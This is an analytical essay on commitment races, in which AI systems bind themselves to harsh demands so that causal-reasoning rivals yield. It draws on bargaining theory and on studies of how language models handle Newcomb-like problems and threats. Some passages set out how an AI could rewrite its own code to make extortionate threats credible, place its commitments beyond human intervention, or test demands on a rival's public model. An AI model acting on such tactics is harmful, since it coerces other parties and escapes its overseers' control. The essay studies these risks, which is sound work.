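# Could early commitments against causal AI systems fix who owns what for good?

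## The question and the argument behind it

A party to a bargain can sometimes get more by giving up its own freedom to compromise, as long as the other side finds out in time. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, act for different owners and must divide 100 units of a new resource. A has irreversibly rebuilt its own controls so that it will fight if offered fewer than 89 units. B has inspected the controls and has no doubt that A would fight. A fight would hurt both sides, and B expects it would leave B with the equivalent of about 10 units, while agreeing would give B 11. If B wants only to end up with as many units as possible, and treats A's controls as one more fact about the world, it agrees.

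A single lopsided bargain over 100 units might not matter much. But if A and B belong to a small group that holds most of the power in the world, and nobody has owned the resource before, the same tactic could decide how a great deal more is divided, possibly for good. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *The Commitment Races problem* describes agents that rush to make binding commitments before others do. Kokotajlo was not certain that this is a big problem, but would not have been surprised if solving bargaining proved more important than giving AI systems the right values. The essay mostly discusses commitments that conflict and lead to war, but things could also go wrong if the commitments work and whoever made them keeps the gains.

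### How B decides

B's reasoning follows causal decision theory, the rule that an agent should choose the act whose effects it expects to be best, taking as given whatever the act cannot affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes what an act causes from what it is merely evidence for. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it does not cause it to. A causal agent, meaning one that follows the theory, judges an act only by the effects it expects the act to have.

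The philosopher David Lewis's version makes this exact. The agent lists the hypotheses $K_1, K_2, \dots$ about how the things it cares about depend on what it does now, gives each a probability, and scores an act $a$ by

$$EU(a) = \sum_i P(K_i)\,U(K_i \,\&\, a)$$

The weights $P(K_i)$ are the same for every act the agent considers. Refusing cannot make it less likely that A bound itself earlier, so B does not count such a reduction as a benefit of refusing.

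On these numbers, a demand as harsh as A's also works only if the target is nearly certain that the binding is real. Say B puts probability $q$ on A's binding being real, and thinks that A would settle for an equal split if it were bluffing. Accepting gives B 11 units either way. Refusing gives B $10q + 50(1-q)$ on average, which is less than 11 only if $q$ is above 0.975.

In game theory, taking the 11 units is B's best response, meaning the act that gives an agent the highest payoff given what the others do or have committed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* similarly describes a rational player as one who picks the action that leads to the outcome she likes best, given the other players' actions. The 10 units that B would salvage from a fight are its disagreement payoff, which is what a party gets if there is no agreement and the parties carry out their threats.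 A chose 89 because it leaves B with slightly more than its disagreement payoff.

### What makes a commitment credible

Here A is the committer and B is the target. A's advantage rests on a credible commitment, which means that A binds its own future conduct in a way that B can see and expects A to carry out. The classic treatment is by the economist Thomas Schelling. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth \$20,000 and who would like to pay \$16,000. Announcing a limit of \$16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would pay more if pressed. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit \$5,000 if the price goes above \$16,000. At a price of \$17,000, the house would now cost the buyer \$22,000 in all, which is more than it is worth to them. The buyer really would now refuse to go higher, so the seller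 can either accept \$16,000 or keep the house.

The trick works only if the buyer cannot cancel the bet and the seller can see it. A secret bet would limit the buyer's options without influencing the seller. Schelling added that whether such devices are available depends on who the parties are and on the institutions around them.

AI systems may have more ways to make binding commitments than people do. Kokotajlo points out that a machine might make a devastating commitment just by changing its code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) notes that the ability to commit generally strengthens whoever has it, and that it may make threats believable as well as promises. The paper adds that some commitments will be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives owners a reason to leave the decision to the machine.

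*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats the AI systems that developers deploy as the developers' moves in a game. A's stubbornness may therefore be its owner's choice, made because stubborn systems get better deals.

The setting is a multipolar world, where several parties hold substantial power and none can dictate to the rest. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes the fully multipolar case as one where no AI system has a decisive advantage and no outside law has much force over all of them. Without effective law, a threat to fight is more plausible than it would be between two firms in the same city, and A cannot go to court if B later takes back some of the 89 units.

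### The Ultimatum Game

Economists have a simple model of bargains like this one, the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, and the basic version has no second round. With 100 units at stake, the proposer names nonnegative shares $x$ and $y$ with $x + y = 100$. The responder chooses $\delta = 1$ to accept or $\delta = 0$ to reject, and the payoffs are $\delta x$ for the proposer and $\delta y$ for the responder.

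In the standard prediction, a responder who cares only about its own payoff accepts any positive offer, because refusing leaves it with nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest positive amount, so if units are indivisible the split is 99 to 1. The bargain between A and B differs because B still gets 10 units if it refuses, and because A itself made its offer final, rather than the rules of the game.

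The game has other equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. If the responder's strategy is to reject anything below 50, and the proposer knows it, the proposer does best to offer 50. Güth and Kocher (2013) explain in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that a threshold like this can support any division as an equilibrium. Theorists usually set these equilibria aside because a responder who wants only units never gains by rejecting a low offer once it has been made. It will matter a good deal whether a target can make such a threshold believable anyway.

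People depart from the standard prediction in these experiments. Güth, who published the first of them with two students in 1982, reports with Kocher that proposers typically offer around 40 to 50% of the sum and that responders reject most offers below 20%. This is not quite evidence against causal decision theory, which covers how an agent should pursue its goals but not which goals it should have. A responder who minds unfair treatment enough can reject a low offer and still be choosing the act with the best effects. But the results do mean that the success of A's tactic depends on B's goals as well as its decision rule, since a causal B that hated getting the smaller share of an 89–11 split might well fight.

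### A target that someone can predict

Logical decision theory is a family of rival views on which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone computes or predicts that output. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, by Yudkowsky, contrasts it with the causal view through a case called Parfit's Hitchhiker. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies finds you lost in the desert and offers you a ride to town if you will pay \$1,000 on arrival. A causal agent wouldn't pay once in town, because it would already have had the ride and would only lose money by paying. The driver foresees this and leaves the causal agent in the desert. A logical agent pays, because it reasons that if its procedure had produced "don't pay", it would never have reached town. In the case of the 100 units, the same reasoning might lead B to refuse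 the 11 if A could have predicted the refusal, since A would then have had little reason to bind itself. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has a fully general formal version of the theory.

### The argument in five premises

The case for lasting divisions can now go into numbered steps.

1. Causal agents yield to commitments that are already in place.
2. Some party can commit early, visibly and credibly, without colliding with others that are also committing.
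3. Targets do not become resistant before it matters.
4. The parties can enforce the resulting division, and they do not renegotiate it.
5. No stronger party later overturns it.

If all five hold, early commitments against causal agents could fix who owns what for good. (Philosophers and AI researchers speak of "lock-in" here, meaning roughly that far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely afterwards.)

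Premise 1 is nearly true by definition if B wants only units. The main exception is reputation. If B expects to meet many other committers, giving in to A may invite more demands, so refusing could have better effects. Kokotajlo accepts that reputation settles most everyday cases, which is why few people give bullies their lunch money, but thinks that the stakes can be high enough, or the reputational effects weak enough, that reputation doesn't matter.

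In premise 2, a commitment is "early" if the other side learns of it before making its own, and the date matters little. The encyclopedia's article on game theory gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns, one of which decides months before the other. If neither knows the other's plan when it decides, they are in effect moving at the same time. If B binds itself to a minimum of 60 units before it has learned anything about A, the two demands add up to 149 units when only 100 are available, and the two sides end up in a fight that both meant only as a threat. Schelling described the same accident with letters that cross in the post.

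Threats may also not be easy to communicate. Leskelä suggests that AI systems may find it much easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion, because verifying a commitment often takes some work from the other side, and a target doesn't want to help verify a threat against itself. But mutual inspection could also help the committer. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports a finding by Kovarik and colleagues that agents able to simulate each other can cooperate where distrust is the only obstacle, but that simulation can also make new threats possible.

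Premise 3 concerns a commitment-resistant disposition, a settled way of choosing that makes harsh demands unprofitable for whoever makes them. The encyclopedia's article on causal decision theory suggests that a causal agent could have one, since cultivating a disposition in advance can be rational under the theory even when the act it later produces is not. If B anticipates A's commitment, making itself stubborn can have good effects. Schelling stressed that a target must show its stubbornness before the committer binds itself, because afterwards it only brings on the fight.

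Premise 4 is about keeping a division after winning it. Suppose B hands over the 89 units and five years later seizes 20 of them back. Unless A can prevent or punish this, and doing so is worthwhile for A, the split was only temporary. The parties might also undo it peacefully. Even Schelling's house buyer faced this risk, because the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, while threatening to sell at \$16,000 if the third party refused.

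A and B also may not stay the strongest parties. Suppose a third system, C, appears a decade later and could defeat both of them together. C never agreed to the 89–11 split and has no obvious reason to respect it. It might leave the split alone, or it might make its own demand on A, whose 89 units are the larger share. Premise 5 rules out any later party that overturns the division.

The conclusion needs all five premises, but a one-time gain needs only the first two and part of the third. A needs B to be unprepared on the day of the demand, even if not every target stays exploitable forever. If B becomes resistant a month later, it can refuse the next demand, but A already has the 89 units.

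If each premise had, purely for illustration, an 80% chance of holding given that the ones before it held, the first three would all hold about 51% of the time and all five about 33%. The premises also affect one another, so nobody should judge each in isolation. A binding that A can never undo supports premise 2 because it is more credible, and premise 4 because it stops A from bargaining the division away. But if B has made an equally permanent binding without knowing about A's, neither can back out of the fight.

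## What an early commitment can take from a causal agent

The first premise of the argument was that causal agents yield to commitments already in place. How much they give up depends on what they expect to have if they refuse. A fight would leave B with 10 of the 100 units. Suppose it would also leave A with 10. If B were certain that A would carry out its threat, A could take just under 90.

B will rarely be that certain. Let $q$ again be B's probability that the threat is real, with a bluffing A settling for an equal split. B accepts a demand of $x$ as long as the share left to it is at least what refusing would bring on average:

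$$100 - x \ge 10q + 50(1-q), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad x \le 50 + 40q$$

A can demand up to 86 units at $q = 0.9$ and up to 70 at $q = 0.5$. So A can gain 20 units over an equal split even when B thinks there is a 50% chance that A's threat is a bluff.

The 40 in the formula is the gap between the 50 units B would get from a bluffing A and the 10 it would salvage from a fight. If B could salvage 30, perhaps because it has better defences, the gap would shrink to 20, and even a threat that was certain to be carried out would get A no more than 70. A's own losses in a fight don't change this limit, but they do affect whether A wants to take the risk.

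A has to choose its demand without seeing $q$. Suppose it thinks B's $q$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. B would be sure to accept a demand of 70. It would accept a demand of 80 only half the time, and otherwise there would be a fight, so A would average 45 units. On these assumptions, A's best demand is 70. A demand as high as 89 makes sense only if A can be fairly sure that its threat has convinced B.

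### When it pays to refuse

Refusing today may also help B in later dealings. Suppose B expects that benefit to be worth $R$ units. Then even if B is certain that A will fight, A has to leave B at least $10 + R$, so A can demand at most $90 - R$.

A demand for 89 fails as soon as $R$ is greater than 1. An extreme demand leaves the target almost indifferent between accepting and refusing, so a small side benefit is enough to make it refuse. But A can ask for less. If $R$ is 5, A can still take 85, and B gets an equal split only if $R$ reaches 40. Reputation alone usually reduces what a committer can take without eliminating it.

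A causal agent can count $R$ because refusing changes what future rivals expect. Suppose B expects ten more bargains of the same size, and a rival who thought B would yield would take 90 units instead of 50 in each. If refusing today makes each of those demands 10 percentage points less likely, refusing is worth $10 \times 0.1 \times 40 = 40$ units, and A can get no more than half. If the later bargains are over only 10 units each, refusing is worth 4 units, and A can take 86.

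Reputation is likely to protect B poorly in a bargain that could fix who owns what for good. When the parties divide most of a new resource, the stakes are likely to be large compared with anything they bargain over afterwards, so later dealings matter little. Reputation would protect B better if B expected to face many rivals over many resources of similar size.

Rivals also have to find out about the refusal. If B refuses in private, or if the fight looks like an accident to everyone else, $R$ is close to zero.

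A different problem arises when everyone knows which bargain is the last. Refusing in that bargain has no later benefits, so B yields. Everyone can foresee this, so refusing in the bargain before it won't persuade anyone that B will refuse in the last one. B therefore yields there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier bargain. But this reasoning holds only if everyone is sure that B wants only units. If rivals think there is even a small chance that B is stubborn by nature, an early refusal makes that seem more likely, so B may gain by refusing even if it isn't stubborn.

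Even repeated dealings with no known end don't guarantee that B will hold out. Kokotajlo points to the folk theorem, a game theory result which implies that a very wide range of outcomes, including lopsided ones, can be stable when patient players meet repeatedly. B might hand over most of the resource every year because it expects A to punish any refusal, and A might punish refusals to keep B handing it over.

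### "Bullies" and "cowards"

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races problem*, makes a broader claim about consequentialists, meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether their options result from somebody's malice. Kokotajlo calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and "cowards" because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up.

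Both traits come from the same rule. A and B could be two copies of one program, with A demanding 89 units because B will yield, and B yielding because A is already committed. If B had committed first, it would get the 89 units. The advantage comes from committing first, and a cleverer agent in B's position would still do best to accept.

In Kokotajlo's account, agents learn about one another on their own timelines, and "first" refers to the order in which they learn. So the target can lose by learning more. Before B inspects A's controls, it may put $q$ at 0.5, which limits A to 70 units; after the inspection, the limit is 90. B would have been better off if A had known in advance that B would never look. But if A is already bound, B's ignorance only makes a fight more likely.

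Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect this to be worse among AI systems than among people, and they correspond to different parts of the formulas above. A machine can easily rewrite its own code, and perhaps show others the result, which raises $q$. More devastating threats leave the target with less after a fight. If B would be left with nothing, a threat that was certain to be carried out could take nearly all 100 units. $R$ may be small because an AI system may not believe that it lives among many other powerful agents who would exploit a display of weakness. Some AI bullies may also be harder to retaliate against, which makes their threats less risky to make.

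The essay contrasts this with a toddler who would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't have carried out the threat to any serious extent, so $q$ was close to zero. People generally find it hard to bind themselves for life. Kokotajlo's example of someone who manages it is Inigo Montoya, a fictional character driven to it by his father's murder.

These are conjectures about machines that did not exist in 2019, and Kokotajlo describes the essay's claims as strong but weakly held. The claim about credibility is probably the least secure, because B must be able to tell that the code it inspects is the code that will later run. If B thinks there is a one in four chance that A has kept a hidden override, $q$ is 0.75 and A's limit is 80.

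### Whether other agents would yield too

These formulas apply to any target that compares accepting with refusing after it has seen the commitment, and picks the better of the two. That would include many agents that reject causal decision theory.

The main philosophical rival to causal decision theory is evidential decision theory, on which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. An evidential agent can choose differently from a causal one when its choice is evidence about something already fixed. But if B has inspected A's controls and is certain that A is bound, refusing can't be evidence that A isn't, so an evidential B also takes the 11 units. It might refuse if it hadn't looked yet and A was good at predicting it, because refusing would then suggest that A had foreseen the refusal and stayed unbound.

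In some cases, a causal agent is harder to extort than an evidential one. One example is XOR Blackmail, which comes from a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares and appears in a transcript in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A perfect predictor knows whether a scandal that would cost the agent \$150 million has happened. It sends a letter asking for \$100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Paying after receiving the letter would mean that there was no scandal, so an evidential agent pays. A causal agent refuses because paying cannot undo a scandal. A logical agent also refuses, because an agent that always refuses gets the letter only when there is a scandal, and never pays.

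Another weakness is specific to causal agents. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an Adversarial Offer in which a seller has two boxes at \$1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put \$3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and both know it.

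Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing the \$3, so on average he pays \$1 for 75 cents. A causal buyer buys a box anyway, because he treats the contents as fixed. If he thinks the seller predicted box 1 with probability $p_1$, box 2 with probability $p_2$ and no purchase with probability $p_0$, the chance of finding money is $p_0 + p_2$ in box 1 and $p_0 + p_1$ in box 2. These chances add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 50% or more, and he values that box at \$1.50 or more.

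In a second version, the loss is certain. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer foresees that on Tuesday he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents, even though he could have kept all his money by turning down both offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that he can't bind himself on Monday to buy nothing on Tuesday.

The seller can make this work with accuracy well below 75%. Guessing at random which box the buyer will take would make her right half the time, and any accuracy above that is enough if she adjusts the prize. At 55% accuracy, she could set the prize at \$2.10. A causal buyer would then value at least one box at \$1.05 or more, but the box he bought would contain about 95 cents on average.

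The causal buyer could decline the seller's offer and lose nothing, but once A is bound to its demand, B loses something whatever it does. The seller profits because the buyer ignores what his own choice reveals about the boxes. B makes no comparable mistake about A, whose controls are just as B believes them to be. A buyer who tosses a coin that the seller can't predict may also escape the original offer, although Oesterheld and Conitzer construct variants that get around this. Tossing a coin after seeing A's commitment would not help B, because it would lead to a fight half the time.

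| Situation | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Logical agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has seen that A is bound to demand 89 units | Accepts 11 | Accepts 11 | Refuses, if A could have predicted the refusal |
| Adversarial Offer | Buys a box and loses money on average | Buys nothing | Buys nothing |
| XOR Blackmail | Refuses to pay | Pays | Refuses to pay |

The first premise of the argument about lasting shares doesn't need to be limited to causal agents. An early committer could profit from any target that takes observed commitments as given, and replacing causal agents with evidential ones wouldn't solve the problem. A rival could also use the Adversarial Offer to drain resources from a causal agent without making threats.

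### What a rival could know about its target

A bound itself because it expected B to yield. For that it didn't need to know which decision theory B follows, only how B was likely to behave. If A's alternative was an equal split, and B accepts the demand for 89 with probability $p$, binding itself pays on average when

$$89p + 10(1-p) > 50$$

This holds if $p$ is above about 0.51, so A could make the demand of a stranger as long as slightly more than half of such strangers would give in.

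Some targets would be much easier to predict than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a rival with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, point out that interacting agents already often run on the same model family, partly because users choose from the few most capable models. If B runs on a model that anyone can use, A can test its demand on that model thousands of times before making it.

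Rehearsals like this would probably be informative. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had various language models play the Ultimatum Game as proposer and responder, and varied the size of the stake and whether the opponent was a human or an AI. The models differed from one another, but their behaviour was predictable given the stake and the types of player.

The version of B that A meets may still differ from the one A rehearsed with. B's owner can give B private instructions, train it further, or let it think for longer. If B were instructed to refuse anything below 40 units, A's rehearsals would be misleading, and if A didn't know about the instruction, the two would end up in a fight. B's owner would want to announce such an instruction, but so would an owner who hadn't given one. A would have to decide how much to believe the announcement, just as B has to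 decide how much to believe A's threat.

### How current AI systems reason about such problems

Most tests of decision-theoretic reasoning in language models derive from a dataset, now called DTBench, that Oesterheld and several co-authors released in 2024. Its questions concern variants of Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, one box contains \$1,000 and a second contains either \$1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. A very reliable predictor has put the million in the second box only if it expected you to take just that box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the second box, because people who do that nearly always find the million.

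DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as what a given decision theory recommends in a given case, and 130 about what the model itself favours. Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of the 407, and Cooper checked every one independently (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks. A model at that level has little trouble working out what a causal agent would do, which helps both the party making a commitment and the party it targets.

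In the 2024 work, models that understood the theories better also tended to favor evidential decision theory more. Anthropic reproduced the result on its own recent models in June 2026, and found that models understood the theories better and agreed more with the evidential answers when they used more computation on a question.

A model that gives the evidential answer in a Newcomb-like problem wouldn't necessarily resist a threat it had already seen, since an evidential agent yields to A just as a causal one does. Better evidence comes from 102 of Anthropic's transcripts, in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory, a version of logical decision theory, or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that the recommendation matched the evidential one, and it chose that answer every time. In the other 12, it concluded that functional decision theory supported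 the causal answer instead of the evidential one, and it followed functional decision theory in 10. These cases are few, but they suggest that the model leans towards a theory on which refusing A can be rational.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports an even clearer preference. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory as the correct theory 100 times out of 100.

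Stated preferences like these may partly reflect what the models have read. In the XOR Blackmail transcript, Mythos 5 recognised the problem, recalled the paper it came from and that paper's argument, and then gave what it called the expected answer. Anthropic allows that the model's awareness of being tested may have played some part. Some models may also favour the evidential choice simply because they misunderstand causal decision theory. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 responses from 15 models on 64 generated problems and found that 84% on average supported the evidential choice. But the models scored 93.8% on questions about evidential decision theory and only 48.7% on questions about causal decision theory.

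Kundu and colleagues put nine models in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100%, and sampled ten decisions per setting. With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning, as a causal agent would, that it had no control over a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity and then dropped back to zero.

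So a rival can't assume that a language model is causal or that it isn't, and models from different companies differ a great deal. The written reasoning of the models that cooperated was mostly about maximising their own payoff, and rarely about the total payoff. They cooperated because they expected a similar player to make the same choice. But A has already made its choice and B knows it, so similarity gives B much less reason to hold out.

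Bargaining experiments come closer to the case of A and B. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had the model Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. One requested a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted on it. A single "no" left every group with its fallback payoff. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone. On each of the 83 offers that would have cost some group points, that group's representative voted no. B behaves the same way in the formula, accepting what beats its fallback and rejecting what doesn't. The voters used their vetoes to protect their groups' fallbacks, but not to hold out for more. But nobody in these games had made a binding threat, and the voters' goals came from their instructions.

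The same games suggest that models may be worse at A's role than the formula assumes. A needs to find a demand that B will barely accept. The model choosing the offer was given everyone's payoffs and told that it needed three votes, yet it picked a plan that benefited everyone in only 6 of 60 attempts. Picking at random would have succeeded about half the time. When Ali also showed it how many groups gained under each plan, it succeeded in 31 of 60.

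Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) study explicit threats in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a model's user and the model either gives in or doesn't. In one, a competitor will spend \$100 on negative advertising unless the user leaves a local market. They tried to make the model respond the same way to a harmless substitute, such as a threat to burn the \$100. Fine-tuning achieved this much better than a simple prompt, as did a procedure that detects the substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary one and responds to that. If B had a surrogate goal like this, a failed threat would do B's owner less damage, but B would still give in as often as before, so A could take just as much.

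Training may also change how causal a model is. The report on Kimi describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, played Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. A player who cooperated lost one point and gave the other player two. The researchers sampled 16 responses at a time, graded each by its average score against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If eight of the 16 cooperate, the cooperators average about −0.07 points and the defectors about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though each player would score 1 point if everyone cooperated and nothing if everyone defected.

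After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential option to the causal one and 2 moved the other way. The researchers think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games this close to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. They expect more general multi-agent training to put weaker and noisier pressure on models to reason causally, though there may be far more of that training. A developer could then end up with more causal systems without intending to. The experiment included no threats, so it did not test whether the retrained Kimi would also concede more to a rival that had visibly bound itself.

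## When several parties try to commit first

So far only A has tried to bind itself, but B and anyone else who wants a share have the same reasons to commit early. This creates a commitment race, in which each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have done. The argument's second premise requires that some party can win this race without its commitment conflicting with the others'.

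### Why it can pay to commit blind

Suppose A and B can each commit to demanding 80 of the 100 units, and A doesn't know whether B has already done so. A assigns probability $p$ to B being a causal agent that hasn't committed and would therefore yield to a commitment it could see. Otherwise, B has already committed to 80. A fight would leave each with 10 units.

If A commits to 80, it can expect

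$$80p + 10(1-p)$$

If A waits, it splits the units equally with an uncommitted B and accepts 20 from a committed one, so it can expect

$$50p + 20(1-p)$$

Committing is better whenever $p$ is above one quarter. At $p = 0.3$, A should commit even though it expects a 70% chance of a fight.

More generally, if both sides demand $x$ instead of 80, committing is the better choice when $p$ is above $(90-x)/40$. The threshold is 75% for a demand of 60 and 2.5% for a demand of 89. Harsher demands make committing worthwhile even at a higher risk of a fight, because a party that waits may end up with little more than it would get from fighting.

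A would do better still if it could check first whether B has committed. At $p = 0.5$, A would get 50 units on average with an instant check, compared with 45 if it committed without checking. But a B that hasn't yet committed might do so while A is checking. If the chance of that is more than one in six, A should commit without checking. At $p = 0.8$, the threshold falls to about 4%.

Hurrying also leaves A with little time to consider whether 80 is a sensible demand. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that agents would be better off as a group if they learned more before committing, but that each benefits from committing earlier. They may therefore make their most important commitments when they are less wise than they will be later.

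B can reason in the same way, which affects what A should believe about $p$. If they decide simultaneously and neither has a special claim to go first, each commits three quarters of the time in the balanced equilibrium. They then fight 56% of the time, one of them gets 80 units 38% of the time, and they split equally 6% of the time. Each averages 27.5 units. In other equilibria, one party always commits and the other always waits, but the parties would need some way to settle who does which.

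### Two committers and one target

Now suppose B already holds 100 units, and A and another party, D, each commit to taking 60 of them. B can't meet both demands. Suppose also that fighting either or both would leave B with 10. If B gives A 60, it still has to fight D and ends up with 10, so it gains nothing by giving in. A's threat might have worked on its own, but D's threat makes it useless, even if A committed a year earlier.

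A would do better if D learned of its claim in time and respected it. Knowing that B would have 40 units left, D could demand nearly 30 of them. A would get 60 units and B slightly more than 10.

But D doesn't have to respect A's claim. It could commit without looking at what A had done. It could also let A collect the 60 units and then threaten A, whose commitment covered only how to treat B. Being first gives A a secure share only if parties that commit later see A's claim and have some reason to respect it.

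Whether the parties waste resources also depends on how many of them must consent to a deal. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models negotiators who can declare, before each vote, that they will reject anything below some threshold. Each declaration binds with a given probability. If everyone must consent, there is always an equilibrium in which the parties waste some of what they could have shared. Efficient equilibria exist only if there are few enough parties and the declarations are likely enough to bind. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave out anyone who asks for too much. If each of several powers could wreck a settlement by force, their situation looks more like the case where everyone must consent.

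### What bargaining theory predicts

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) formalized Schelling's verbal account of clashes between commitments. Two parties announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party learns what it would lose by backing out of its commitment (its revocation cost), but not what the other would lose. Each then decides whether to stick to its demand or give way.

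*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) analyzes a version where the revocation cost exceeds everything at stake with probability $h$ and is zero otherwise. For any $h$ between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the parties end in deadlock with probability $h^2$. If $h$ is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock. Both parties understand the danger, but each hopes to end up stuck with its demand while the other is free to give way.

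In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, an attempt to commit holds with a fixed probability $h$, and otherwise the party has to back down. Dutta explains that both sides in this model demand everything, and that disagreement always remains possible.

The numbers for A and B show why. Say B has tried to commit to 90 units, and A can wait or try the same. A's attempt makes a difference only if it holds. If B's holds too, they fight and A gets 10, the same as if it had yielded. If B's fails, A gets 90 instead of an equal split. So A loses nothing by trying, and gains 40 units with probability $h(1-h)$. When both try and $h = 0.9$, they fight 81% of the time, and one side takes 90 units 18% of the time.

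If attempts to commit never fail, A no longer gains by challenging B. Ellingsen and Miettinen found that if committing also has a small cost, either party might take everything without conflict, or conflict might be highly likely.

Dutta also shows that the risk of deadlock can disappear when revocation costs can take any value in a range and both parties learn them almost exactly after making their demands. If both face the same cost, they never end in deadlock. If their costs are independent and high costs are common enough, deadlock is again impossible, and an equal split is an equilibrium. This is because a greedier demand leaves the other side with less if it gives way, so the other side is more likely to stick to its own demand.

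Dutta had political disputes in mind. In 2011, the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill. Public support for Hazare grew so large that everyone could see it would be very hard for him to retreat, and the government backed down. AI systems whose commitments rest on reputation might be in a similar position. If they can instead rewrite their own code to make retreat impossible, their revocation costs look more like the all-or-nothing ones that lead to deadlock.

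Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, point out that in models where both sides know the revocation costs and nothing is left to chance, bargaining is typically efficient and commitments affect only who gets what. These models support the second premise best, and models in which commitments decay support it less well. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, describe bargainers who start with incompatible offers and hold out until one side's commitment decays. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the eventual terms are.

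People seem to race to commit less than these theories predict. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs divide 12 euros, with the proposer getting 2 euros and the responder nothing if they failed to agree. A self-interested responder who alone could commit in advance should have demanded 10 euros, but most demanded about half. When both could commit, the responders' demands clustered even more tightly around half, and in later rounds the pairs wasted almost none of the money. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit the results best. An equal split was also an obvious outcome to agree on, and AI systems built by different developers might not have one in common.

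### When both sides want to be fair

Kokotajlo gives an example of how a commitment race could end badly even if nobody set out to exploit anyone. Two AI systems think briefly about such races and then rebuild themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

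The two standards can recommend quite different splits. Suppose A values all 100 units equally, B has no use for more than 50, and a fight would leave both with nothing. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, which here gives each 50 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. That maximum is 100 for A and 50 for B, so each gets two thirds of its maximum, or about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, each makes a demand it considers fair and sees the other as a bully.

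Milder punishments might keep such disagreements from escalating. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, describes two parties that each claim 51% of a pie before seeing the other's claim. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another 0.5% for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers further punishment, but the process levels off with each party holding 47%, so a small overlap between the claims destroys only a small part of the pie.

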